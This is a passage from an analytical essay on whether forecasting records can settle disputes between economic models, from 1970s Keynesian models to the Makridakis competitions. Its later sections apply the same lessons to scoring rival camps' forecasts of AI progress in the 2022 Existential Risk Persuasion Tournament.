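The large models did better in later comparisons. Stephen McNees, whose results Christ summarised in 1993, compared the published quarterly forecasts of organisations that ran such models with forecasts from Nelson's method. The organisations' errors were usually smaller. Their forecasts of the money value of American output missed by an average of about 0.8% one quarter ahead, 2.2% a year ahead and 4% two years ahead. They had less of an advantage over a vector autoregression, a statistical method that forecasts each of several variables from the past values of all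 of them. The organisations were slightly more accurate on most variables but slightly less accurate on real output.

Economists had already adjusted those forecasts by hand. Paul Samuelson once joked that anyone who opened the black box that produced them would find only Lawrence Klein inside. McNees found that the adjustments usually helped, though they tended to be too large. Fildes and Stekler (1999), in *The State of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, also found that the evidence clearly favours adjustment by judgment.

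To test the equations alone, Christ preferred to leave out the adjustments and give each model the true values of its outside inputs, such as tax rates. For eight models tested this way, the typical error for output rose from about 0.7% one quarter ahead to between 2.5% and 4.5% two years ahead. This increase doesn't prove the models wrong, because errors can grow with the horizon even if every equation is correct. When a model uses last quarter's output to predict this quarter's, each random shock carries forward into later quarters.

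### Inflation, unemployment and the Lucas critique

In the Keynesian models of the 1960s, higher inflation went with lower unemployment, so a government could apparently reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation, or the reverse. In the 1970s, inflation and unemployment were both high. American consumer prices rose by about 9% in 1975, and unemployment averaged 8.5%. In *After Keynesian Macroeconomics* (1978), Robert Lucas and Thomas Sargent called the models' predictions "wildly incorrect". By their account, the decade's loose policies should have produced the lowest unemployment since the 1940s, but the country had the highest since the 1930s. Backhouse and Cherrier count 17 places where Lucas and Sargent say the Keynesian models failed.

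The Keynesians had a partial excuse. Christ notes that most models from before 1973 had no variable for the price or quantity of oil, and that most made substantial errors after the oil crisis. A Keynesian could therefore add oil to the model and keep the rest.

But oil can't explain why some economists had doubted the trade-off before the crisis. In the late 1960s, when the trade-off still seemed to hold, Friedman and Edmund Phelps separately argued that it would disappear once people came to expect inflation. Their prediction went against the prevailing view, though neither gave a date or a probability that anyone could score.

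Lucas turned this reasoning into a general argument in 1976, which economists call the Lucas critique. He argued that a model can fit the past well and still mislead a government that changes its policy. Suppose that unemployment is 5% whenever inflation matches what people expect, and that each percentage point of unexpected inflation reduces it by half a point. With u for unemployment, π for inflation and πᵉ for expected inflation:

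u = 5 − 0.5(π − πᵉ)

The mistake then happens in four steps.

1. For twenty years the central bank keeps inflation near 2%, and people expect 2%. An economist who knows nothing about expectations plots unemployment against inflation and finds the line u = 6 − 0.5π.
2. The economist treats the line as permanent and tells the government that 6% inflation would bring unemployment down to 3%.
3. The government lets inflation rise to 6%. Unemployment does fall to 3%, because people still expect 2% inflation.
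4. People learn to expect 6%. None of the inflation is now unexpected, so unemployment returns to 5% while inflation stays at 6%.

The 6 in the economist's line was 5 plus half of expected inflation, so it changed when the policy did. Lucas's followers therefore wanted to build models from things that a change of policy would not affect, such as people's preferences and the available technology. People in these models would work out for themselves what to expect from the government. Jacob Marschak had similarly warned in 1953 that predictions go wrong if the economy's structure changes after economists estimate their model.

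The Lucas critique does not apply to forecasts made while policy stays the same. In the example, the economist's line could forecast very well for twenty years and then fail as soon as a government relied on it. A good forecasting record therefore doesn't show that a model can predict the effects of a new policy. Similarly, someone who has predicted AI progress well under present policies may have little idea what a treaty to slow it down would do.

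### Whether the record or the theory brought the Keynesian models down

Lucas and Sargent attributed the fall of the Keynesian models to failed predictions as well as bad theory. Diebold puts the theory first. He traces the trouble to the late 1960s and early 1970s, when economists grew dissatisfied with models that simply assumed prices and wages adjust slowly and that treated expectations crudely. The inflation and unemployment of the 1970s, and studies such as Nelson's, then made matters worse. The dates fit his account, since Phelps and Lucas had published important parts of the alternative by 1972, before the oil crisis.

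Backhouse and Cherrier question whether "failure" is the right description. The Keynesian builders knew that their models were messy and accepted this in order to use all the available evidence. Ando replied to Lucas and Sargent that no statistical theory could tell an economist whether such a large approximation was good enough, so builders had to check and improve it informally. The critics considered hand adjustment a fatal weakness, but commercial clients were paying for it. The two sides disagreed about what a model was for, which forecast errors could not have settled.

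The forecasting contests also favoured statistical methods with very little theory, and many forecasters moved towards them. Interest in those methods grew quickly in the 1970s, and in 1980 Christopher Sims made an influential case for vector autoregressions. Academic theorists mostly followed Lucas instead, although his approach had no comparable forecasting record.

Central banks took neither course completely. They kept large systems of equations, and economists such as Ray Fair and John Taylor worked out how to include forward-looking expectations in them. Diebold reports that by 1997 the Federal Reserve and the International Monetary Fund both used such models. Federal Reserve staff had long combined a model's forecast with the judgment of colleagues who followed particular industries. Their superiors also wanted more than accuracy. Three people who worked at the Fed under Arthur Burns,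 its chairman for most of the 1970s, recalled that when the staff prepared three options for a policy meeting, he wanted the middle one to describe the policy he already preferred.

### Money and spending come apart

Monetarists had a chance to guide policy around 1980. They started from the identity MV = PY, in which M is the quantity of money, P the price level and Y real output. V is velocity, the number of times a year the average dollar is spent. Since V is defined as total spending divided by money, the equation is always true. It becomes a theory only if velocity is predictable, because then money growth determines spending growth. In the United States, the velocity of M1, which is roughly cash plus checking accounts, had risen by about 3% a year for three decades. If that continued, 5% annual growth in M1 would mean about 8% annual growth in spending.

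In October 1979 the Federal Reserve began to target money growth, and Margaret Thatcher's government in Britain announced its own targets the next year. The velocity of M1 in the United States, which had been rising, then fell. Friedman saw rapid money growth and warned in 1983 and 1984 that high inflation would soon return. Consumer prices rose by about 4% in 1984 and by less than 2% in 1986. In Britain the main measure of money grew by nearly 20% in the first year, against a ceiling of 11%, but inflation fell.

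In *Has Macro-Forecasting Failed?*, Zarnowitz concludes that neither Keynesian nor monetarist models produced forecasts reliable enough to guide policy. He also credits the Federal Reserve's roughly monetarist tactics with finally ending high inflation. The policy could succeed even though the forecasts failed, because restricting money growth severely enough raises interest rates and reduces spending even if nobody can predict the velocity of money.

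One older relationship between money and spending held up better than the trend. In 1954 Henry Latané reported that, between 1919 and 1952, the ratio of M1 to national output was close to 0.100 + 0.795/R, where R is the interest rate on long-term bonds in percent. Christ tested the equation again in 1993 and was surprised to find that it still worked about as well as it had nearly forty years before. Bond rates fell from about 14% in 1981 to 9% in 1986, so a monetarist who used Latané's equation to allow for interest rates had reason to expect velocity to fall from 6.4 to 5.3. The equation would not have fixed the forecasts, though, because the forecaster would have had to predict interest rates first.

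The Federal Reserve stopped setting targets for M1 in 1987 and gave up relying on a broader measure, M2, in 1993. Central bankers kept the monetarist view that they are responsible for inflation in the long run, but few still used money growth as their main guide to inflation.

### DSGE models before and after 2008

The economists who followed Lucas eventually produced dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, in which households and firms plan ahead, random shocks disturb their plans, and all markets affect one another. Early versions were too simple for practical forecasting. In papers of 2003 and 2007, Frank Smets and Raf Wouters showed that a larger version could forecast about as well as a vector autoregression. This forecasting record interested central banks and helped Lucas's followers gain influence.

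Rochelle Edge and Refet Gürkaynak examined that record in *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?* (2010). They gave a DSGE model of the Smets and Wouters type only the data that forecasters had at the time, and compared its forecasts with those of a vector autoregression, private forecasters and the Federal Reserve's staff. The DSGE model did about as well as the others, but all the methods predicted inflation and growth very poorly during the calm years before 2008.

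Edge and Gürkaynak explained why this was a weak test of the model. Suppose a central bank foresees that inflation will rise to 4%, and raises interest rates by just enough to keep it at 2%. If the bank does this every time, inflation moves only in ways nobody could foresee. The best possible forecast is then always 2%, and an economist with a perfect model does no better than someone who writes down 2% every quarter. A correct model could therefore forecast as badly as a wrong one, so Edge and Gürkaynak concluded that forecasting ability in such a period is not a good way to judge models.

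The financial crisis was a much harder test. In the last quarter of 2008, American output fell at an annual rate of more than 8%. Most of the DSGE models then in use at central banks had no banks that could fail and few borrowers who could default, and they did not predict a collapse on that scale. Neither did professional forecasters who used other methods. The crisis was evidence against nearly everyone's model, so likelihood ratios gave little reason to prefer an existing rival. Economists learned more about what their models were missing. Robert Solow, a Nobel laureate, told a committee of the US Congress in 2010 that the whole DSGE approach failed a basic test of common sense.

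DSGE modellers responded by adding finance to their models. In *Inflation in the Great Recession and New Keynesian Models* (2015), Marco Del Negro, Marc Giannoni and Frank Schorfheide took a pre-crisis type of model, in which lenders charge risky borrowers more, and gave it data up to the end of 2008. It predicted a sharp contraction and only a modest fall in inflation, which is roughly what followed. Although this type of model predated the crisis, they chose it knowing what had happened.

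In 2016 Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, described DSGE models as seriously flawed but improvable. Many central banks have treated them that way, running them alongside other models and using judgment to adjust the results.

### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

The most recent large test began with a public dispute in early 2021, when Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, warned that President Biden's $1.9 trillion relief plan could bring inflation of a kind not seen for a generation. That March he gave rough odds of one in three to each of three outcomes: lasting high inflation with weak growth, the Federal Reserve tightening policy so hard that it risked a recession, and rapid growth without an inflation problem. The same month, Federal Reserve policymakers' median projection for 2022 inflation was 2.0%. Actual inflation that year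 was close to 6% on the measure they use.

Summers predicted the fall in inflation less well than the rise. In June 2022 he said that containing inflation would require about five years of unemployment above 5%, or one year at 10%. By the end of 2023 consumer price inflation had fallen from a peak of 9.1% to 3.4%, and unemployment had stayed below 4%. Economists who had called the inflation "transitory" said they had been right. Their opponents replied that more than two years was not transitory. Few people had said in 2021 how long "transitory" meant, so no one could settle the dispute.

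The rise in inflation also did not confirm the reasoning of everyone who had predicted it. Summers and Blanchard had worried mainly that the relief plan would overheat the economy and drive up wages. *What Caused the U.S. Pandemic-Era Inflation?* (2023), by Blanchard and Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, traced most of the early surge to energy prices, food prices and shortages, and found that the tight labour market became important only later. Scoring only the inflation forecasts, without separate ones for wages and energy prices, would have given the overheating theory too much credit.

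The Bank of England made a similar mistake and asked for an outside review. In November 2021 it forecast that British inflation would peak at about 5% the following spring. Inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up energy prices. Bernanke, who led the review, reported in April 2024 that the Bank's forecasts had become less accurate, but that other central banks had made similar errors in very unusual circumstances. He was more critical of the staff's outdated software and of their central model, a DSGE model called COMPASS, which had serious shortcomings that they worked around with repeated manual adjustments.

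Bernanke made twelve recommendations, and the Bank agreed to act on them. He wanted better models and more use of alternative scenarios, which describe what would happen if, for example, energy prices stayed high. He also advised the Bank to drop its fan charts, shaded diagrams showing how likely it thought different levels of inflation were, because he found that the public learned little from them. Dropping them may well improve communication, but scenarios without probabilities can't be scored the way fan charts can.

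### A verdict on each episode

| Models | What happened to them | What did most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Klein's model, tested on 1948 | Left standing | The test covered one year of disputed data, and the naive rules could not replace the model |
| Large Keynesian models in the 1970s | Discredited among academic theorists, reshaped in central banks | A rival theory, with help from high inflation and Nelson's comparison |
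| Monetarist models in the 1980s | Discredited as a guide to policy, though their long-run view of inflation survived | Failed forecasts of velocity |
| DSGE models after 2008 | Reshaped | The crisis, which exposed the missing financial sector |
| Models used in 2021 to 2023 | Left standing, with repairs under way at the Bank of England | Large errors that most forecasters shared, followed by an outside review |

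Monetarism is the clearest case of failed forecasts leading people to abandon a model of the economy, but the circumstances were unusual. Its adherents had staked their policy on one number, official statistics showed within a few years that the number was wrong, and central banks could go back to setting interest rates without waiting for a new theory. The AI risk camps have not staked nearly as much on any single measurable quantity, so a failed forecast is more likely to lead them to revise part of a worldview, as DSGE modellers revised their models, than to abandon it.

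## Do forecasting competitions show which theory is right?

Economists could dispute a model's record for decades partly because each contest covered only a few variables over a few years. The forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues have run much larger contests, known as the Makridakis or M competitions, which compare forecasting methods on hundreds or thousands of series. A series is a list of past values, such as a brewery's monthly sales. The organisers hold back the most recent values, entrants forecast them from the earlier ones, and the organisers rank the methods by average error.

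### Simple methods against sophisticated ones

The competitions grew out of a quarrel over a study of 111 time series that Makridakis and Michèle Hibon presented to the Royal Statistical Society in London in 1979. They had found that simple exponential smoothing forecast more accurately than ARIMA equations, the kind Nelson had tested against the Federal Reserve's model. Exponential smoothing moves the last forecast part of the way towards the latest value. If the forecast for May was 100, the true figure was 110, and the method closes 30% of the gap, the forecast for June is 103.

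The statisticians in the audience did not believe the result. In *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*, Hyndman quotes Chris Chatfield's suggestion that Makridakis and Hibon were "more at home with simple procedures" than with ARIMA. Maurice Priestley maintained that a method's success depended on identifying the model "which the series obeys". Makridakis and Hibon replied that the evidence contradicted his theory.

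To answer the charge of incompetence, they organised a larger contest with other forecasters. *The accuracy of extrapolation (time series) methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) reported how 24 methods did on up to 1,001 series, at six to eighteen forecast horizons. The complex methods were again not reliably better than the simple ones. The rankings changed with the error measure and the forecast horizon. Averaging several methods' forecasts generally gave better results than the individual methods did.

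Critics still objected, and in 1983 Paul Newbold argued against using a single competition to settle such a complex issue, according to MOFC's *M1 competition*, a history by the competitions' organisers. Simple methods did well again in a third competition, published in 2000 with 3,003 series. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020), in *Forecasting in social settings*, date the end of the debate to that competition, about twenty years after the meeting in London. Statisticians kept working on ARIMA, which became competitive after they found better ways of choosing the equations.

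Machine learning had a similar history. The only neural network in the third competition did badly, and none of the more than 60 algorithms in a 2006 follow-up contest beat the earlier entrants. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018) report in *The M4 Competition* that in the fourth competition, which had 100,000 series, 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of statistical methods. The winner, a hybrid of statistics and machine learning, had an average error almost 10% smaller than that of the organisers' own combination. All six pure machine-learning methods were less accurate than that combination, and only one beat a naive benchmark that assumed no change apart from the seasons.

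In the next competition, pure machine learning won for the first time. Entrants forecast 42,840 series of sales at the retailer Walmart (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2022, *M5 accuracy competition*), and the winning entry averaged several models built from decision trees. But only 7.5% of teams beat a benchmark based on exponential smoothing.

The data had changed as well as the algorithms. The longest series in the 2006 contest had only 126 values, which Hyndman considered too few for a good neural network. With the Walmart data, a model could learn about one product in one shop from thousands of related series. Anyone who concluded from the earlier competitions that machine learning was bad at forecasting was generalising from short, mostly unrelated series.

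### Why averages win

Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos also ran old and new methods on the data from three of the competitions. The table shows some of their results. Errors are relative to a naive rule's errors on the earlier part of each series, and lower is better.

| Method | 1982 data | 2000 data | 2018 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as last time | 1.79 | 1.50 | 1.70 |
| Best method of 1982 (exponential smoothing with a seasonal adjustment) | 1.46 | 1.31 | 1.41 |
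| Modern ARIMA | 1.38 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| Modern exponential smoothing | 1.35 | 1.16 | 1.27 |
| Average of the two modern methods | 1.32 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Weighted combination that came second in 2018 | 1.28 | 1.11 | 1.17 |

Modern ARIMA beats the 1982 winner on this measure, even on the 1982 data. But the 1982 winner still has a lower percentage error, which is the measure the organisers used at the time, at 17.0% against ARIMA's 18.9%.

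Averaging helps because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If one forecast is 10 too high and another is 6 too low, their average is only 2 too high. In general, the squared error of an average of two forecasts equals the average of their squared errors minus a quarter of the squared gap between them. In this example, that is 68 − 64 = 4. The more the forecasts disagree, the more averaging improves on picking one of them at random.

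When Newbold and Clive Granger reported in 1974 that combined forecasts did well on 106 series, Priestley objected that combining could help only if the ARIMA model was inadequate, because otherwise its forecast alone would be the best possible. He was nearly right, though a correct model can also gain from averaging if the forecaster has to estimate its coefficients from a short series. Priestley took his objection as a reason to doubt combinations, but the later competitions suggest he should have doubted that forecasters could find the true model.

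The success of combinations also makes it hard to infer from the rankings which theory is right. One method in an average may assume that a trend will continue indefinitely, while another assumes that it will fade. These assumptions can't both be true of the same series, but a forecaster can use the average without believing that it describes how the world works.

### Methods without explanations

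The M competitions were not designed to test explanations. Armstrong and Lusk (1983), in *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)*, note that the 1982 contest included only methods that extrapolate from past values, because the organisers had no data on causes. The organisers also usually concealed what each series measured, so an entrant who knew why beer sales vary from year to year would not have known which series to apply that knowledge to.

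The competitions did test a theory about forecasting: that the model that best fits the past will best predict the future. That theory did badly, and researchers eventually gave it up. But to compare explanations of beer sales, a judge has to score forecasts based on those explanations.

### Exchange rates and the random walk

Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff ran such a contest in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (1983). They compared three leading structural models with a random walk. The structural models explained exchange rates by differences between countries in money supply, income, interest rates and, in one model, trade balances. In a random walk, each change is unpredictable, so the best forecast of any future rate is today's rate. They tested the models on the dollar's value against the German mark, the yen, the pound and an average of currencies, one, six and twelve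 months ahead.

Meese and Rogoff gave the structural models the actual future values of their inputs, such as the money supply, which a real forecaster would not have known. The random walk still did at least as well as the models. Its typical error in forecasting the pound twelve months ahead was about 10%, compared with about 14% for the structural models.

The result has mostly held up. Meese and Rogoff found signs that the models might do better at horizons beyond a year. In 1995 Nelson Mark reported that economic conditions helped to predict some exchange rates up to four years ahead, but in 1999 Lutz Kilian found little support for this using more data and stricter tests. In 2005 Yin-Wong Cheung, Menzie Chinn and Antonio Garcia Pascual tested newer models and found that some beat the random walk for a particular currency and horizon, but none did so consistently. In a 2013 survey, Barbara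 Rossi found that success depended on the choice of model, inputs, period and horizon, and that the random walk was still very hard to beat.

Economists still kept most of the theories. One of the losing models drew on Rudiger Dornbusch's 1976 work, which explains why exchange rates can overshoot when the prices of goods adjust slowly. That work remained in textbooks, and Rogoff gave a lecture celebrating it twenty-five years later. However, economists stopped expecting such models to predict exchange rates over the next few months.

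In 2005, Charles Engel and Kenneth West offered a defence of exchange-rate theories that forecast poorly. An exchange rate, like a share price, depends on what traders expect far into the future. Today's rate already reflects what they know, so it moves mainly in response to news, which nobody can predict. Engel and West showed that if traders give enough weight to the distant future, and changes in economic conditions tend to last, the theories themselves imply that exchange rates follow something close to a random walk. Even knowing next year's money supply is then of limited help in forecasting next year's exchange rate, because that rate will depend on what traders expect for the years after that.

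Their argument also had a testable consequence. If exchange rates reflect expectations, today's rates should help predict later economic conditions. Engel and West found modest evidence that they do. A camp that explains away a poor forecasting record should also be able to derive a testable consequence from its explanation, because an excuse without one would protect any theory equally well.

### Good models that miss and bad models that hit

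In *On not evaluating economic models by forecast outcomes* (2011), the Oxford econometricians Jennifer Castle and David Hendry argue that forecasts are a poor way to judge economic models of any kind. They call a model valid if it correctly represents the process that produced the data up to the time of the forecast. Both valid and invalid models may forecast well or badly.

An invalid model can forecast as well as a valid one, so good forecasts don't establish that a model is valid. Ptolemy's astronomy wrongly put the Earth at the centre of the planets' motions, but it predicted where the planets would appear about as accurately as it fitted past observations, because the planets kept moving in the same way. In economics, Alan Carruth, Mark Hooker and Andrew Oswald suggested that their model's successful forecasts of unemployment supported efficiency-wage theory, which holds that firms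 pay more than they must in order to get better work. Michael Clements and David Hendry reply in *Evaluating a Model by Forecast Performance* (2005) that such success is not a good way to judge a model.

A valid model can forecast as badly as an invalid one, so a judge needs evidence beyond a poor record to know whether a model is invalid. Castle and Hendry give the example of Apollo 13, which NASA expected to reach the Moon in 1970. An oxygen tank exploded on the way and the crew had to return without landing, but nobody concluded that Newton's laws were wrong.

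Bad measurement can have the same effect. A British model of the demand for money included the interest that people gave up by keeping money in a current account. After a tax change in 1984, banks began to pay high interest on such accounts, so people gave up much less. Forecasters who still used the old measure made very large errors. With the measure corrected and the coefficients unchanged, the model was as accurate as before.

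### When the average moves

Castle and Hendry blame most serious forecast failures on location shifts, which are sudden and usually unexpected changes in a variable's average level. Hendry (2017), in *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics*, uses the idea to explain why investment managers complained during the financial crisis of seeing several supposedly extremely rare events in a row. Such a run is very unlikely if the average has stayed the same, but after the average shifts, values that are now normal look extreme by the old standard.

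A made-up country shows how a shift can ruin a true model's forecasts. Its unemployment rate has averaged 4% for decades, and each year half of any gap between unemployment and its average disappears. With u for the unemployment rate and m for its average, and leaving out random shocks:

this year's u = m + 0.5 × (last year's u − m)

An economist has discovered this equation and knows that m is 4. Then a change in the law raises m to 8, and the economist doesn't notice. The table compares three ways of forecasting each year from the year before. The last column uses a different form of the economist's equation, which predicts that this year's change will be half of last year's.

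| Year after the change | Actual unemployment | True model with the old average | Same as last year | Half of last year's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 7% | 5% | 6% | 7% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 5.5% | 7% | 7.5% |
| 4 | 7.75% | 5.75% | 7.5% | 7.75% |

Everyone's forecast is wrong in the first year. After that, the economist keeps predicting that unemployment will fall back towards 4%, and is wrong by two points every year. Someone who follows the naive rule of repeating last year's figure is wrong by one point in the second year and by a quarter of a point in the fourth. The naive rule forecasts better even though the person using it knows nothing about unemployment and the economist is wrong about only one number.

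*Deciding between alternative approaches in macroeconomics* (Hendry, 2018) recommends using forecasts like those in the last column after a shift. These forecasts use the economist's knowledge of how fast gaps close, but don't assume that unemployment returns to a fixed average. Hendry tried both forms of a simple equation on Japanese exports, whose annual growth collapsed in the financial crisis. The ordinary form had a mean squared error of 0.56 and the adjusted form 0.29. Both forms came from the same estimated equation, so the difference in scores reflects how Hendry used the equation and can't be evidence about whether it was valid.

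British Treasury forecasters faced a situation like the invented example. In Ericsson's (2016) interview *Economic Forecasting in Theory and Practice*, Hendry recalls that a 1986 law made credit much easier to get. Consumers borrowed heavily and spent more than their incomes for about three years, while the Treasury's models, which Hendry's work had influenced, kept predicting that spending would return to its old relationship with income. Hendry also came to think that shifts explained much of Nelson's success against the Federal Reserve's model, because Nelson's equations predicted changes and so adapted quickly to a new average.

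### How much the argument excuses

Castle and Hendry are right that a single miss does not refute a theory. But their further claim, that we can't use forecasting performance to tell good models from bad ones, doesn't follow from the fact that either kind can forecast well or badly. A medical test can be wrong about both healthy and sick people and still be informative, as long as it is right more often than it is wrong.

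Suppose valid models beat a naive benchmark in 60% of years and invalid ones in 40%. One good year then favours a model's validity by a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 to 1, but 14 good years out of 20 favour it by about 26 to 1. Location shifts weaken this evidence, however. The economist in the example missed four years in a row because of one change in the law, so those four misses should count as little more than one.

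The Apollo example also supports forecasting more than it first appears to. As Castle and Hendry acknowledge, NASA's methods correctly predicted the spacecraft's new path almost immediately after the explosion and throughout its return to Earth. People trusted Newton's laws because they had long predicted accurately, and one accident outside the laws' subject matter did not change that. A failed forecast can't be excused on the same grounds if the theory behind it has no such record.

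Location shifts don't excuse a model that loses in calm periods. If random shocks in the invented country are typically about one percentage point, the true model's mean squared error before the change in the law is 1.00, against 1.33 for the naive rule. After unemployment settles around 8%, the model's error is 5.00 and the naive rule's is 1.33. A valid model of this kind should therefore beat the naive rule between shifts. If its builder blames every defeat on a shift but can't identify any period in which the model won, the explanation is much less believable.

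Sometimes even a valid model can only tie with a naive rule. Engel and West's argument implies this for exchange rates, and Edge and Gürkaynak's implies it for inflation when a central bank offsets every rise it can foresee. In both cases the theory explains why the naive rule should be hard to beat, which is a good reason not to reject the theory after a tie. But the tie is not a reason to accept it either, so its supporters need to find another question on which it does better than the naive rule.

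### Friedman's standard

Milton Friedman argued in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) that the test of a theory is whether its predictions come true for the things it is meant to explain, even if its assumptions are unrealistic. He gave the example of an expert billiard player, whose shots can be predicted well by assuming that the player calculates the geometry, even though the player doesn't.

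Friedman's standard is less crude than ranking forecasters by their scores. The predictions can be about past events, as long as the person making them doesn't yet know what happened. A theory also has to come with a statement of where it applies. For example, the formula for a body falling in a vacuum predicts well for a heavy ball dropped from a roof and badly for a feather, so a physicist can legitimately exclude feathers if they do so beforehand.

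In 2001, Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian applied a similar standard to models that predict American inflation from unemployment. They found that over the previous fifteen years these models had done no better than assuming that inflation over the next year would equal inflation over the last, and concluded that such models were not a useful guide for policy. Castle and Hendry call this claim unsubstantiated, because a shift can make a model's forecasts wrong without making its estimate of a policy's effects wrong. In the invented country, a training scheme that lowers unemployment by half a point might still do so after the average has moved to 8%.

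That is possible, but somebody has to show that the scheme works. A government could try it in randomly chosen towns and compare them with the rest, which would also be a test by prediction in Friedman's sense. Without successful forecasts or an experiment, the economist's estimate rests on the theory alone, which Friedman objected to in his comment on Christ's test of Klein's model.

Friedman's standard also handles Ptolemy better than Castle and Hendry's example suggests. They mention in a footnote that Ptolemy's errors were larger and more systematic than those of Copernicus, so even the ordinary record contained some evidence against him. Astronomers got much clearer evidence from a question on which the theories made different predictions. In Ptolemy's system, Venus always stays between the Earth and the Sun, so it should never look nearly full. In 1610, Galileo saw through his telescope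 that it sometimes does. This refuted Ptolemy's arrangement of the planets, though not Tycho Brahe's, in which the Sun circles the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun.

### Trend lines and AI risk

In AI, the counterpart of exponential smoothing is to take the best scores on each benchmark over the past few years and extend the line. A forecaster who did this might well outscore every camp in the dispute about AI risk. They could do so without knowing that the numbers had anything to do with AI, just as entrants in the M competitions forecast beer sales without knowing what the numbers measured. Their success would be no evidence about whether the systems that reach the predicted scores will share their makers' aims. An average of all the camps' forecasts might do better still. An official who needed a date could sensibly use that average, but not to decide which camp's account of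 the danger to believe.

Some camps do predict departures from the trend. The AI Futures Project, for example, expects a speed-up. If the group is right about the speed-up but too early about its date, extrapolating the trend will be more accurate than the group's forecasts every year until the speed-up happens, and then badly wrong. A judge who stopped scoring the year before would pick the wrong winner, but one who accepted "not yet" indefinitely would never find the group wrong. The group can avoid both problems by giving a probability for each year, so that each year without the speed-up lowers its score by a definite amount and the year of the speed-up, if it comes, raises its score by a definite amount.

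A judge could apply Friedman's standard to every camp by finding questions on which its worldview implies a different answer from the trend, then scoring its forecasts against the trend on those questions. For Narayanan and Kapoor, the questions might concern how slowly companies adopt a capability that already exists.

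## Which groups have forecast AI progress best?

Most scored forecasts about AI come from contests that compare professions rather than opposing views on AI risk. People who work on AI have usually been more accurate than skilled forecasters from outside the field, and nearly everyone has underestimated progress. But the gap between the two groups is wide only on a few questions about AI's abilities and almost disappears on a broader set of questions.

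### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats to humanity. The other 80 were superforecasters, people who had been among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics.

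Participants gave probabilities for catastrophes as late as 2100 and for dozens of nearer events. Over four stages, they exchanged arguments and could revise their probabilities. The institute offered money for accurate forecasts and for persuasive explanations. Because forecasts about 2100 can't be scored for decades, it also rewarded participants who correctly predicted the others' answers. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the four-month process hardly changed either side's views.

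Neither group was a random sample of its profession. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A reader commenting on the institute's post *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

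By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities AI experts and superforecasters assigned to four AI results. Three are benchmark scores, and the fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio, experts to superforecasters |
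|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.30 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.47 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.16 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.74 |

Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. A reader who started with even odds on which group was the better guide to AI would end up more than 98% sure it was the experts.

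### Why 65 to 1 is too much

That calculation treats the four results as independent, but all four depended on how quickly language models improved at reasoning and at using what they had read. If the results had a correlation of 0.5, then by the formula for linked questions, the four would carry about as much information as 1.6 independent ones. The typical ratio in the table is about 2.8, so the odds would be 2.8 to the power of 1.6, or about 5 to 1, and the same reader would be about 84% sure of the experts. The correlation is a guess, but any plausible figure removes most of the experts' lead.

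The experts also did badly in absolute terms. Someone who had given each of the four results a 50% chance would have beaten the experts by about 31 to 1 and the superforecasters by about 2,000 to 1, by the same naive multiplication.

The two groups tied across all 38 questions, which also covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and further indicators of AI progress. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

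The questions on green technology suggest why the experts' advantage did not last. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Specialists in both fields expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate in AI but less accurate in green technology. The climate experts and the AI experts were different people, so one group's bias doesn't explain both results. Specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and AI may happen to be a field where progress was fast.

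Individual participants also scored worse than two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A good average score can therefore be misleading, because someone who always predicted no change would have received one in this tournament while missing every advance in AI.

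The participants did have some skill. Educated members of the public who answered the same questions scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance from the middle of a group to its bottom 3%. Averaging also helped, as in the Makridakis competitions. The participants' median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Weak evidence suggests that these median forecasts beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend.

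The next large batch of questions closes in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. This question can help the experts much more than it can hurt them, because a yes would favor them by 9 to 1, while a no would favor the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1.

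### Forecasters who expected fast progress

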